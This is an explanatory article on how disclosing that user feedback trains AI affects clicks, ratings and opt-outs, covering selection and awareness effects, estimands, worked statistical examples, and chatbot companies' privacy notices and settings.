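# How telling users that their feedback trains AI changes the feedback

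## What user feedback is taken to show, and why disclosure matters

Deployment feedback is any signal that people leave while using a live AI system, such as a click on a search result, the minutes spent on a video, or a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. Companies use these signals to train chatbots, as well as the recommender systems that choose which videos, songs or products a person sees. The signals are plentiful and cost little to collect. Many companies tell users about this training through a notice, setting or message, called a training-use disclosure. Users who know that a skip or rating will shape a later model may skip or rate differently, or refuse to share their data. The disclosure then partly shapes the record that analysts use to infer what people want.

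Preference inference means using what people do to estimate what they want. It requires a rule for interpreting actions as evidence of preferences, and developers have a customary rule for each kind of signal.

### The signals and their usual readings

A click usually counts as a sign of interest. In an explanation of its recommender archived in 2022, YouTube called a click on a video a strong indication that the person would also find it satisfying. But it said it had learned in 2011 that people do not necessarily watch what they click, so it also considers viewing time. In a company example quoted by Social Media Today, a tennis fan watches 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights and a few seconds of match analysis, and YouTube concludes that the fan found the highlights more valuable. A skip counts as evidence against the item.

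According to YouTube's current help page, the recommender uses likes to predict interest in similar videos and dislikes to work out what to avoid. Pressing either button therefore records an opinion of one video and also affects which videos are recommended later. A person who knows this may press the button only to change their recommendations.

Likes, stars and thumbs are explicit feedback because the user means to state an opinion. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as a click or a skip, that isn't meant to state a preference. Developers train on both kinds. Few people give ratings, although these look like the cleaner evidence. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 study of a chat assistant for software developers, users rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users gave thumbs ratings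 to fewer than 2% of reports, so the researchers used link clicks to measure success instead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, also warns that raters select themselves and may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. With so few ratings, a few dozen people who change their habits after reading a notice could visibly shift the totals.

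Chatbots add two signals, regenerations and edits. Users regenerate a response by asking the chatbot to answer the same prompt again, which developers generally interpret as dissatisfaction with the first answer. Edits are harder to interpret. Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with fictional characters, reported that users regenerated about 20% of responses, edited 3% and rated 1%. It interpreted an edit as a sign of great frustration, since the user had typically tried several regenerations before rewriting the reply by hand. At the coding company Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues instead track whether the AI's own edits to a program stay in the program, as they describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

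None of these rules always holds. In a forum post titled *Extend*, one ChatGPT user complained that when they regenerated answers because of server errors, they then had to say whether the new response was better or worse than one that had never appeared.

Users also leave feedback in their next message, when they rephrase a request or correct a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found such messages useful for understanding users but noisy as training material. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree about the noise. They asked models to revise answers that real users had criticised. The larger of their two models resolved the issue in 89% of cases when it was given the criticism, and in 70% when it was not. However, when they filtered the criticisms, a model classified only 47.9% as relevant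 to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were more like asking for a pasta recipe and then mentioning that it should be vegan, which is poor evidence of what anyone else wants.

### A short history

Learning from such signals is much older than chatbots. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten set questions, and compared the students' clicks with human judges' opinions of how relevant each result looked. Some students saw Google's own ranking, while others unknowingly saw the top two results swapped or the whole page reversed.

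Joachims and colleagues found that the clicks were "informative but biased". Students trusted the top position. When a student clicked just one of the top two results under the normal ranking, the click went to the first in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges preferred it, but to the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where they preferred that one. Students also settled for less relevant links when the results as a whole were worse. The researchers therefore advised against reading a click as approval and treated it as a comparison. If a student passed over the second result and clicked the third, they inferred only that the third looked better to the student than the second. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' about 81% of the time in the first phase of the study, while the judges matched one another 89.5% of the time.

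The 81% figure comes from people who thought they were helping with a general study of web search and did not know that the researchers were interested in their clicks on the results page. It measures how well clicks reveal preferences when people aren't thinking of their clicks as data. The study did not test whether the figure would hold for people who know that their clicks train the ranking, since that was outside its purpose.

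In 2008 Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a television recommender from viewing records alone. They stressed that such records contain no true negatives: a person who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Nor does more viewing mean more love. A favourite film may get one viewing and a merely pleasant series one every week, and a television may be on while its owner sleeps. Their solution was to split each observation in two. If *r* is the number of times a person watched a show in full, the inferred preference is 1 when *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the confidence in that inference is

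*c* = 1 + *αr*

where *α* is a constant that worked well at 40. A single full viewing thus enters the calculation as a "yes" with weight 41, and a show never watched enters as a "no" with weight 1. This has a consequence for users who act on purpose. Someone who leaves a series running in order to get more like it adds a heavy false "yes", while someone who avoids a show they would enjoy adds only a light false "no".

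Chatbot developers adopted this approach. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model, which scores candidate replies, on labels that Chai's users had produced by chatting. One scheme labeled a reply bad if the user regenerated it and good otherwise. Another labeled the last few replies before a user left as unengaging. Choosing replies by such scores lengthened conversations by up to 70%, though longer conversations are not necessarily better. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared several signals and found that a chatbot tuned to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people answer when provoked. A signal that combined the user's expressed joy with message length cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

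Companies now routinely train AI on user feedback and say so openly. Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals and can ship a retrained model as often as every five hours. OpenAI, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, tells users that ChatGPT improves through further training on their conversations unless they opt out. It adds that if a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, it may train on the entire conversation. Opted-out users who know this may withhold ratings to keep their conversations out of training, so a missing rating may reflect that concern more than the quality of the answer.

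### The assumption behind the readings

When a listener skips a song after ten seconds, the streaming service infers that she does not like it. That inference is safe if her reaction depends on the song and not on the system that learns from the reaction, a condition known as the exogeneity assumption. Under this assumption, she would skip the song whichever system played it and whatever that system did with the skip.

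Now suppose that she enjoys the sentimental song and would gladly hear it once a month, but skips it because she expects the service to fill her week with similar ones. The log entry is the same and so is her taste, but the link between her taste and her action has changed. She is a strategic user, someone who chooses present actions partly for their effect on what the system will do later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a nearly identical case, and its survey found real ones. One participant reported not giving a thumbs-up to songs they liked, for fear of a feed full of similar artists.

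Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, claim that the assumption rarely holds for human users. Their argument does not require so strong a claim, and how often the assumption fails is an empirical question. A listener who has no beliefs about the recommender, or does not care what it plays next, has no reason to give feedback that differs from her immediate reaction. The incentive also differs between products. Skipping a song on a music service changes that listener's own recommendations, whereas training a chatbot mostly changes a model that millions of people share, so a single user has less to gain from steering it.

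Disclosure can affect even signals that look involuntary. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry imagine Facebook trying to avoid the problem by replacing likes with a measure of how long a user lingers on each post. In their example, once users learn of the switch, they start to manage their scrolling as well.

### When disclosure is a confound

Analysts usually compare feedback between two model versions, countries or periods, and a confound can ruin such a comparison. A confound is a factor that both affects the outcome and differs between the things compared, so its effect mixes with the effect under study.

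In an invented example, a company offers version A of a chatbot in spring, and users regenerate 20% of its answers. In summer the company adds a message saying that regenerations train the model. In autumn it offers version B, and users regenerate 15%. Version B may be better, or the message may have lowered the rate, either because users who refuse training left (a selection effect) or because those who stayed regenerated less once they knew where the data went (an awareness effect). The company cannot tell from the log which explanation is right, because both the version and the message changed between spring and autumn.

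The confound can arise even when a company shows everyone the same notice. If half the users in one country read it and a tenth of those in another do, the two groups differ in what they know. Users' beliefs about how their feedback is used can also create the confound without any notice. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new recommendation algorithm and sees clicks on "like" go up. The increase could mean that users prefer the new recommendations, or that they like them less and are clicking more often to change what the algorithm shows them.

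If the company instead assigns users to the two versions at random, in the same weeks, and shows everyone the same disclosure, the disclosure cannot confound the comparison. Irvine and colleagues took a similar approach at Chai. Because their tests ran at various times of day and year, with a changing mix of users, they compared each new system only with a baseline that ran alongside it.

Showing every user the same disclosure still leaves a measurement problem. The message may lower the regeneration rates for both versions, and randomly assigning users to versions cannot reveal by how much, because everyone in the data saw the message. If it lowers both rates equally, the ranking of the two versions will stay the same, but it may lower one more than the other. Suppose people hold back ratings mainly in conversations about their health, and version B is better than version A mainly on health.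 The data would then understate version B's advantage.

### Three possible answers

Disclosure may distort the feedback users give. In the model of Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, data from strategic users under one algorithm do not reliably predict what the same users would do under another, and a developer who ignores this will draw wrong conclusions about what those users want.

Disclosure may also have little effect, because few people notice it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Although a button differs from a privacy notice, people who overlook a control on the screen may well overlook a sentence in a settings menu.

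Disclosure may instead improve the signal, because people who know that they are training a system begin to teach it. In the model of Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, strategic behaviour can also give a platform with a fixed algorithm cues that it would otherwise miss, provided that the user and the platform want sufficiently similar things. However, feedback meant to teach a system can be a fair guide to what a user wants next while misrepresenting their opinion of the item they rated. One participant in the music study by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved punk and wanted to hear similar bands.

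## Defining what is to be estimated

Whether a thumbs-up for a Blink-182 song the user hates counts as an error depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to learn its estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, urges researchers to define it precisely and independently of any statistical model. "What users want" is too vague to be an estimand, because it could mean what people would do if they did not know about the training, what they would do if they fully understood it, or what they would endorse after thinking it over.

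### Three targets

The unaware target is how people would behave if they did not know that their behaviour trains an AI. In Cen and colleagues' model, a naive user responds to each item with whichever action brings the most immediate enjoyment, and platforms typically treat this behaviour as the "ground truth" about tastes. This target suits an analyst who wants to know whether an answer pleased its reader.

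The informed target is how people would behave if everyone had taken in the disclosure. Some would act strategically, as in Cen and colleagues' example of a cat video on Instagram. The choice to click can depend on how long someone plans to keep watching, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a woman would get 1 unit of enjoyment from the video. She believes that clicking on it will fill her feed with cat videos worth 0.5 each, while ignoring it will bring a mixed feed worth 0.8 each. If she plans to watch three more videos, clicking gives her 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and ignoring gives her 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so she clicks. If she plans to watch ten more, clicking gives 6 and ignoring gives 8, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed.

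A user's choice also depends on what she believes about the algorithm, and she may be wrong. An analyst who wants to estimate what informed users would choose therefore has to specify what those users know. Someone who learns that likes train the model may act differently from someone who learns that viewing time does, and a notice that mentions only "improving our services" leaves people to guess which behavior is used.

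The informed target suits a company that wants to predict the feedback it will get after making a disclosure more prominent. It isn't necessarily the more truthful target. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that some people may gain by misreporting their preferences when a developer combines many people's feedback to train one model.

The reflection target is what people would endorse after thinking it over. Economists have long separated this from what people are observed to choose. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They see no reason to doubt a child's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they suspect that a worker who puts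 all her retirement savings into her employer's shares has misjudged the risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, an impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self decides whether to stay only when the impulse is absent. A platform that sees only the length of a visit can't tell which self prolonged it. This can happen even when the user knows nothing about training, so the unaware and reflection targets can differ greatly even where disclosure has no effect.

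A definition based on reflection must also specify when the person's preferences are evaluated. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by the preferences a person holds at a chosen time of evaluation, so a different time can give a different answer. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a task brings a loss of 4 units when it is done and a gain of 6 units one period later, and the person gives everything in the future half weight. Well in advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to do it. On the day, the loss is immediate, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person backs out.

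No log contains the reflection target, but researchers can ask people again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their own chatbot conversations soon afterward and again about 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations with both ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Eight people are too few to show how large such a drop usually is. Answering the surveys repeatedly also made one participant more critical of flattering replies, so the surveys changed what they measured.

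People are also sometimes wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important influence on when they wanted AI help with writing, but their choices had almost no correlation with urgency and a correlation of about 0.6 with the effort a message required. *Compass* (2026) describes a way to gather considered wishes during ordinary use. People name a kind of content and choose "See More" or "Avoid", which keeps those wishes separate from their viewing records.

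### Why bias depends on the target

Bias is the average gap between an estimate and the quantity the analyst wants to estimate, so its size and direction are undefined until the analyst names that quantity. The Blink-182 thumbs-up is an inaccurate report of how much the listener enjoyed the song, but an accurate record of how this listener behaves once they know how the service learns. Whether it matches the listener's considered wishes depends on how they feel about the punk songs that follow.

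In an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which of two chatbots looks better depends on what is being estimated. The researchers trained two shopping assistants using a language model in place of human raters. It rated one assistant straight after each conversation, and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then recruited 200 people, gave them requirements such as a television with 8K resolution, and let them question one of the assistants before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

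| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

An analyst interested in immediate satisfaction would judge the assistants equal. One interested in considered satisfaction would prefer the second assistant by more than a point and would say that the early ratings of the first were biased upward by 1.09 points. Both analysts would be using the ratings correctly. The participants were shopping to assigned requirements, so the gap may be a different size for people spending their own money. The gap came from what people learned about the product between the ratings, not from disclosure. Attributing the whole difference between logged ratings and considered preferences to a privacy notice would therefore overstate the notice's effect.

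### Selection and awareness effects

Once the analyst has chosen a target, they can say how far disclosure moves the record away from it. For the unaware target, let *Y*(0) be the share of answers that a given user would like if unaware of the training, and *Y*(1) the share that the same user would like if informed. These are called potential outcomes, and only one can occur at a time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the same idea to chatbot training, where analysts can observe a person's verdict only on the answers that the person saw.

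The company's log contains whichever outcome occurred, written simply as *Y*, and only for people who allow training. The two effects are then differences between averages:

selection effect = average *Y*(0) of those who allow training − average *Y*(0) of all users

awareness effect = average *Y* of those who allow training − average *Y*(0) of those who allow training

Adding these lines cancels the term they share and leaves the logged rate minus the unaware target. Since either effect can be positive or negative, a small total error doesn't mean that both are small.

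The selection effect depends partly on the default setting, because many people never change it. Beshears and colleagues found that, at four companies, 25% to 43% of employees were in the retirement savings plan six months after starting work when they had to sign up themselves, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically. If privacy settings work in a similar way, switching from opt-in to opt-out will change whose feedback a company records without changing anyone's opinion of an answer.

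Users who opt out of training because of the disclosure count towards the selection effect, so a study of only those who stayed in would miss their reaction.

Users also choose whether to rate, so the ratings may not represent all users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a chatbot deployment where estimated quality was 34% from the raw ratings and 83% after correction. A bias that large could easily hide a change of a few points caused by a notice that feedback trains AI.

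### Being told and taking it in

A company can tell users that their feedback trains AI, but it can't ensure that they take the information in. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients don't take their assigned treatment. The standard analysis compares patients by assignment. According to *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, this measures the effect of the assignment and may misrepresent the effect of the treatment itself. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* adds that this is a problem only for some purposes. A health service deciding whether to offer a treatment needs to know the effect of offering it, while a researcher studying what the treatment does needs to know the effect of receiving it.

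*Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* sorts participants into four types according to what they would do under each assignment. Applied to disclosure, this separates people who learn about training only if the company tells them from people who already know, perhaps from the news, and from people who never take it in. The fourth type would know only if the company said nothing, which is hard to imagine. A notice adds knowledge only among people who learn from it. If it has no influence on the others, then

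effect of being told = share who learn from the notice × average change in their behaviour

The condition can fail because a pop-up that irritates people may lower their ratings even if they close it unread. Comparing feedback before and after the notice also misses the effect on people who already knew that their feedback trains AI, because their behaviour had changed before the notice appeared.

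### When the two errors partly cancel

Suppose that every user of an invented chatbot rates the same number of answers. If nobody knew about the training, the 70% who allow it would like 60% of their answers, and the remaining 30% of users would like 40%. The unaware target is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

The log leaves out everyone who refuses, so it would show 60%, a selection effect of +6 points.

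If a quarter of those who allow training become informed and then like 12 points fewer of their answers, the logged rate falls by 0.25 × 12 = 3 points, to 57%. Being told has an average effect of −3 points, while taking in the information has an effect of −12 points on those who do so. The selection effect of +6 points and the awareness effect of −3 points leave a total error of +3 points. If half of those who allow training had become informed, the two effects would cancel and the logged rate would be 54%, so an analyst who compared it with the true rate would detect neither effect.

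The errors cancel only because the analyst chose the unaware target. We can assume that the share of answers users like would fall by 12 percentage points if they were informed, that this holds for all users, including those who refuse training, and that on reflection they would endorse 50% of answers (an illustrative figure).

| Target | Its value | Error of the logged 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 54% | +3 points |
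| Informed | 42% | +15 points |
| Reflection | 50% | +7 points |

Measured against the informed target, the log is 15 points too high, because both sources of error raise it. If everyone who allows training were informed, the log would show 48%, still 6 points too high because of selection. The other 9 points arise because three-quarters of these users have not taken in the notice. A campaign that informed them all would therefore cut the error from 15 points to 6. Measured against the unaware target, the same campaign would take the log from 3 points too high to 6 points too low.

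This example relies heavily on the assumption that everyone would react by 12 points. The log shows that change only in the quarter of people who took in the notice, and they may care more about privacy than the rest. The other three-quarters might not react as strongly.

### Comparing two answers

Analysts often want to know which of two answers people prefer, and a comparison can survive a distortion that ruins an overall rate. This is easiest to see on the log-odds scale. The odds of a like are the probability of a like divided by the probability of no like, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a like rate of 50%, and log-odds of 0.4 to 59.9%. For an informed user rating an answer *x*, write

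log-odds of a like = *u*(*x*) + *a* + *s*(*x*)

Here *u*(*x*) is the preference that an unaware user would show. The uniform shift *a* applies to every answer, for example when informed users give fewer likes overall. The shift *s*(*x*) depends on the content. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry give the example of a strategic user who holds back clicks only on a few unusual comedy videos. For an unaware user, *a* and *s* are both zero.

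If equally informed people rate answers A and B, the difference in log-odds is

[*u*(A) + *a* + *s*(A)] − [*u*(B) + *a* + *s*(B)] = *u*(A) − *u*(B) + *s*(A) − *s*(B)

In the log-odds difference between A and B, the uniform shift cancels, but the content-dependent shifts remain unless they are equal. If *u*(A) = 0.4 and *u*(B) = 0, unaware users like A 59.9% of the time and B 50% of the time. A uniform shift of −2, with no content-dependent shift, lowers these rates to 16.8% and 11.9%. A still leads by 0.4 in log-odds, but its lead in percentage points falls from 9.9 to 4.9. An analyst who subtracts percentages could wrongly conclude that users now care less about the difference between A and B.

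If the company shows A only to informed users and B only to unaware ones, *a* confounds the comparison. Showing both answers to the same mix of informed and unaware users preserves the ranking but shrinks the gap. With half the users informed and a shift of −2, the pooled log-odds differ by about 0.33 instead of 0.4.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same point about reward models trained on pairs of answers. The usual formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt cancels out. As a result, such data can't show whether people liked either answer. The two researchers also doubt that real influences often change every score equally. In their example, readers want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the type of task changes which answer is better as well as how high all the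 scores are.

Disclosure can be just as uneven. Suppose A is a good answer to a personal medical question, which informed users avoid liking. Set *s*(A) = −0.6 and leave B alone. Among informed users, A's log-odds fall from 0.4 to −0.2, and its like rate falls from 59.9% to 45.0%. B stays at 50%. If *f* is the share of users who are informed, A's rate in the pooled log is

59.9% − 14.9% × *f*

With half the users informed, A is still ahead, at 52.4%. It falls behind B once about 66% are informed, even though every user would still prefer A if unaware. An analyst who had chosen the informed target would not consider this reversal an error, since informed people do give B more likes.

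Whether a user is informed is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, something that affects feedback but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. They prove that standard training on pairs of answers ranks each answer by its Borda count, the average probability that people choose it over the alternatives. This can make the reversal happen at a lower share of informed users. If each person always chooses the answer that scores higher for them, unaware users all pick A and informed users all pick B, so B wins once more than half are informed. The unaware users' margin of 0.4 counts no more than the informed users' 0.2, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how strong the preference is.

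More feedback from informed users can't separate *s* from *u*. An answer with *u* = 0.4 and *s* = −0.6 gets a like rate of 45.0%, and so does an answer with *u* = −0.2 and no shift. Telling them apart requires reactions to similar content from both informed and uninformed users, which may not exist if informed users stop asking medical questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a comparable gap in a simulation with two kinds of rater, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They trained three reward models on data in which each kind of rater saw only its own kind of prompt. All three predicted raters' choices on the other kind of prompt with just under 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

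### An unchanged model that seems to get worse

The uniform shift cancels when people rate two answers under the same disclosure, but not between periods with different disclosures. Suppose a chatbot's answers have *u* = 0.4 in both spring and autumn. In spring, nobody knows about the training. A notice appears in summer, and by autumn it has lowered the log-odds of every like by 0.2. The like rate falls from 59.9% to 55.0%, although the model has not changed.

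Collecting more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 10,000 independent ratings in each period, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so a fall of 4.9 points looks decisive. The same shift could also hide an improvement: if the company had improved the model by 0.2 over the summer, the rate would have stayed at 59.9%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues mention a similar case, in which preferences vary with the day or month but the model trained on them does not account for the date. Recording the date would show when the like rate changed, but not how many people had reacted. A fall to about 55% could mean that everyone gave likes slightly less often, or just as well that the log-odds of giving a like fell by 0.8 for a quarter of users while the rest ignored the notice, which gives 54.9%.

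## Finding out who noticed the disclosure, who withdrew and who held back

To distinguish a slight reaction by every user from a strong reaction by a few, an analyst needs to know how many users took in the notice. That number depends on what the company told them and how.

### What chatbot companies tell their users

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 privacy policies, notices and help pages from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, though some documents were much clearer about this than others.

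| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes, after a change in 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

"Not specified" means that a company's documents did not address the practice or described it ambiguously. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. They were also less sure about Google than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, they group it with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out.

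Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on, and turning it off stops this for future chats, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as updated in mid-2026. In 2024 the setting was on by default for adults, but under-18s had to turn it on themselves. ChatGPT's equivalent, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot chatbot opt out of training at any time. They can refuse personalised advertising separately in their Microsoft account controls.

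Anyone who reads the label "Improve the model for everyone" learns something about training, but "Keep Activity" sounds like a setting for chat history, so a user could leave it on for years without learning that it also permits training.

Users also give up more by opting out of some products than others. ChatGPT users who opt out keep their saved chats. Gemini users who opt out lose new chats after 72 hours, along with access to some connected apps. In TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, a journalist saw a warning about human reviewers and decided to turn the setting off, but then left it on to keep his long-running conversations. He is an informed user who objects to the practice, but he appears in the log as someone who allows it, so staying in doesn't prove indifference. If Gemini users give up more by refusing, Gemini's log may also exclude fewer objectors than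 ChatGPT's, even if both sets of users feel the same way about training.

A single "opted out" flag can also be too coarse. OpenAI has separate training controls for voice and for its coding tool Codex, and it may use some cybersecurity sessions to improve its models even when the main switch is off. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts, so many people are missing from the training data because of their employer's contract rather than their own choice.

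### How one company changed its terms

Anthropic's change in 2025 shows how hard it can be to date a disclosure. Before the change, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only with permission, except when users gave ratings. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic reserved the right to train on material users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and said so in a dialog box when they gave feedback.

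Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 28 August, announced that users could now choose whether their chats would be used to improve the company's models. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up window and had until 8 October to decide. After that, they could not continue without choosing. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. It described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out and gave 25 September as the date the new privacy policy took effect.

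Comparing feedback on Claude before and after any one of these dates would put some users in the wrong period. Someone who accepted the terms on 28 August was covered immediately, while another user could wait until October. The new terms also applied only to new or resumed chats. The contrast is even weaker for ratings, because the dialog box had told people about training before the terms changed. A stable rate of thumbs-up across the autumn would therefore be weak evidence about whether disclosure affects ratings.

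In the same change, Anthropic extended data retention to five years for users who allow training and kept it at 30 days for those who don't. Someone who refused may have objected to the longer storage rather than the training, and the setting doesn't record which.

Ratings still reach training through a separate process. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists the thumbs buttons separately from the general setting. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a rating, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on that feedback. Similarly, feedback to Google from someone who has turned Keep Activity off can include the last 24 hours of their chats. OpenAI's rule, described earlier, covers the whole rated conversation.

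Rated and unrated conversations in a training set can come from different populations. The unrated ones come mostly from people who allow training, while the rated ones also come from people who refused it but later rated an answer. Comparing the two groups would therefore confuse differences in answer quality with differences between the people. Following individuals over time could help, but Anthropic detaches ratings from user identities and does not combine them with a person's other conversations.

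Some companies name the feedback their models learn from. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* says that the company's models can learn from combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections. That wording gives readers a reason to think about the buttons, which a notice about "conversations" alone does not.

### The legal duty to inform

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required such disclosures since 2018. Under Article 13, a company that collects personal data from someone must tell them at the time why it is using the data and on what legal basis. It must also say how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide that, and explain the person's rights. Before using the data for a new purpose, it must inform the person. Article 12 requires it to present all this in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

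The legal basis affects who ends up in the data. Some uses require the person's consent beforehand. Others rest on the company's "legitimate interests", which let it proceed unless the person objects under Article 21. The company must point out this right clearly and separately from other information. For European and British users, Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with chats, but on consent to use audio and recordings from Gemini's live mode. People who did nothing are therefore included in the typed chat data but not in the recordings.

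The United States has no comparable federal law. King and colleagues based their analysis mainly on California's privacy law, which requires companies to publish which categories of personal information they collect and why. They often found practices in help pages or product notices that the main policy left out, and they had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

Both laws require a company to make information available but not to ensure that anyone reads it, so the date of a lawful notice marks only when users could have read it.

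### How many people take a notice in

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. A quick-join option let students skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. Those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service said that users would give up their first-born child as payment and that the network could share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. About 98% of the students missed these clauses.

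That result is a good guide to how people treat long documents at sign-up, but it probably understates how many users are reached by a short pop-up that asks for a decision, like the one Anthropic used. Users can still click through a pop-up without reading it, so a recorded choice shows only that they saw it.

Surveys suggest that many chatbot users, but far from all, know their data is used for training. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 Americans how chatbots use people's data. Of these, 47.8% said it was used to train future models, and 22.3% said they did not know. The rest mostly chose other uses, such as providing responses or commercial purposes.

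The 47.8% could be too low or too high. The answers add up to 100%, so participants apparently chose only one, and someone who chose "commercial purposes" may also have known about training. But the question came at the end of the study, after participants had judged 12 descriptions of research projects, many of which mentioned improving an AI with their data, so some may have learned the answer there. The question also didn't cover whether a click or rating trains anything, which is the knowledge that would matter for deployment feedback.

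People seem more likely to notice and use a training opt-out if they see it when they are about to share personal details. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, had ten computer science students complete tasks in a simulated ChatGPT without telling them that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In a second session, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as names or phone numbers. It offered to disguise the details and included a shortcut to the training opt-out. The students became more aware of the opt-out and used it more.

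We can't estimate a rate for the public from ten students. Because the session with the panel always came second, and the panel combined a warning, tools for hiding details and the shortcut, Nezhad and colleagues cannot say how much of the change came from learning about training. Still, in the first session, even these computer science students gave little attention to the opt-out in the settings menu, and that changed only when the panel pointed it out.

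### What people do once they notice

The timing of a privacy notice can matter as much as its content. In *Sleights of Privacy*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2013) found that people revealed less about themselves after reading a notice that offered weaker protection, but in one experiment a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions muted the effect.

If chatbot users behave similarly, a notice at sign-up may barely affect a thumbs-down three months later, while a dialog box that opens when the user presses the button could have a much larger effect. Disclosure could therefore distort ratings but barely change signals that the same product collects without such a reminder. This prediction comes from a study of personal questions rather than ratings, and a company could test it by changing when the notice appears.

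A notice that promises to protect users' data could make them more guarded. *Now That You Mention It* (Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues, 2017) describes an online survey experiment in which some participants first read about companies' good or bad privacy practices. These participants disclosed less of their sensitive and identifying information than the others, even when the text was favourable to the companies. Their stated attitudes to privacy did not change. The researchers concluded that people have dormant privacy concerns, which surface when something makes them think about the subject.

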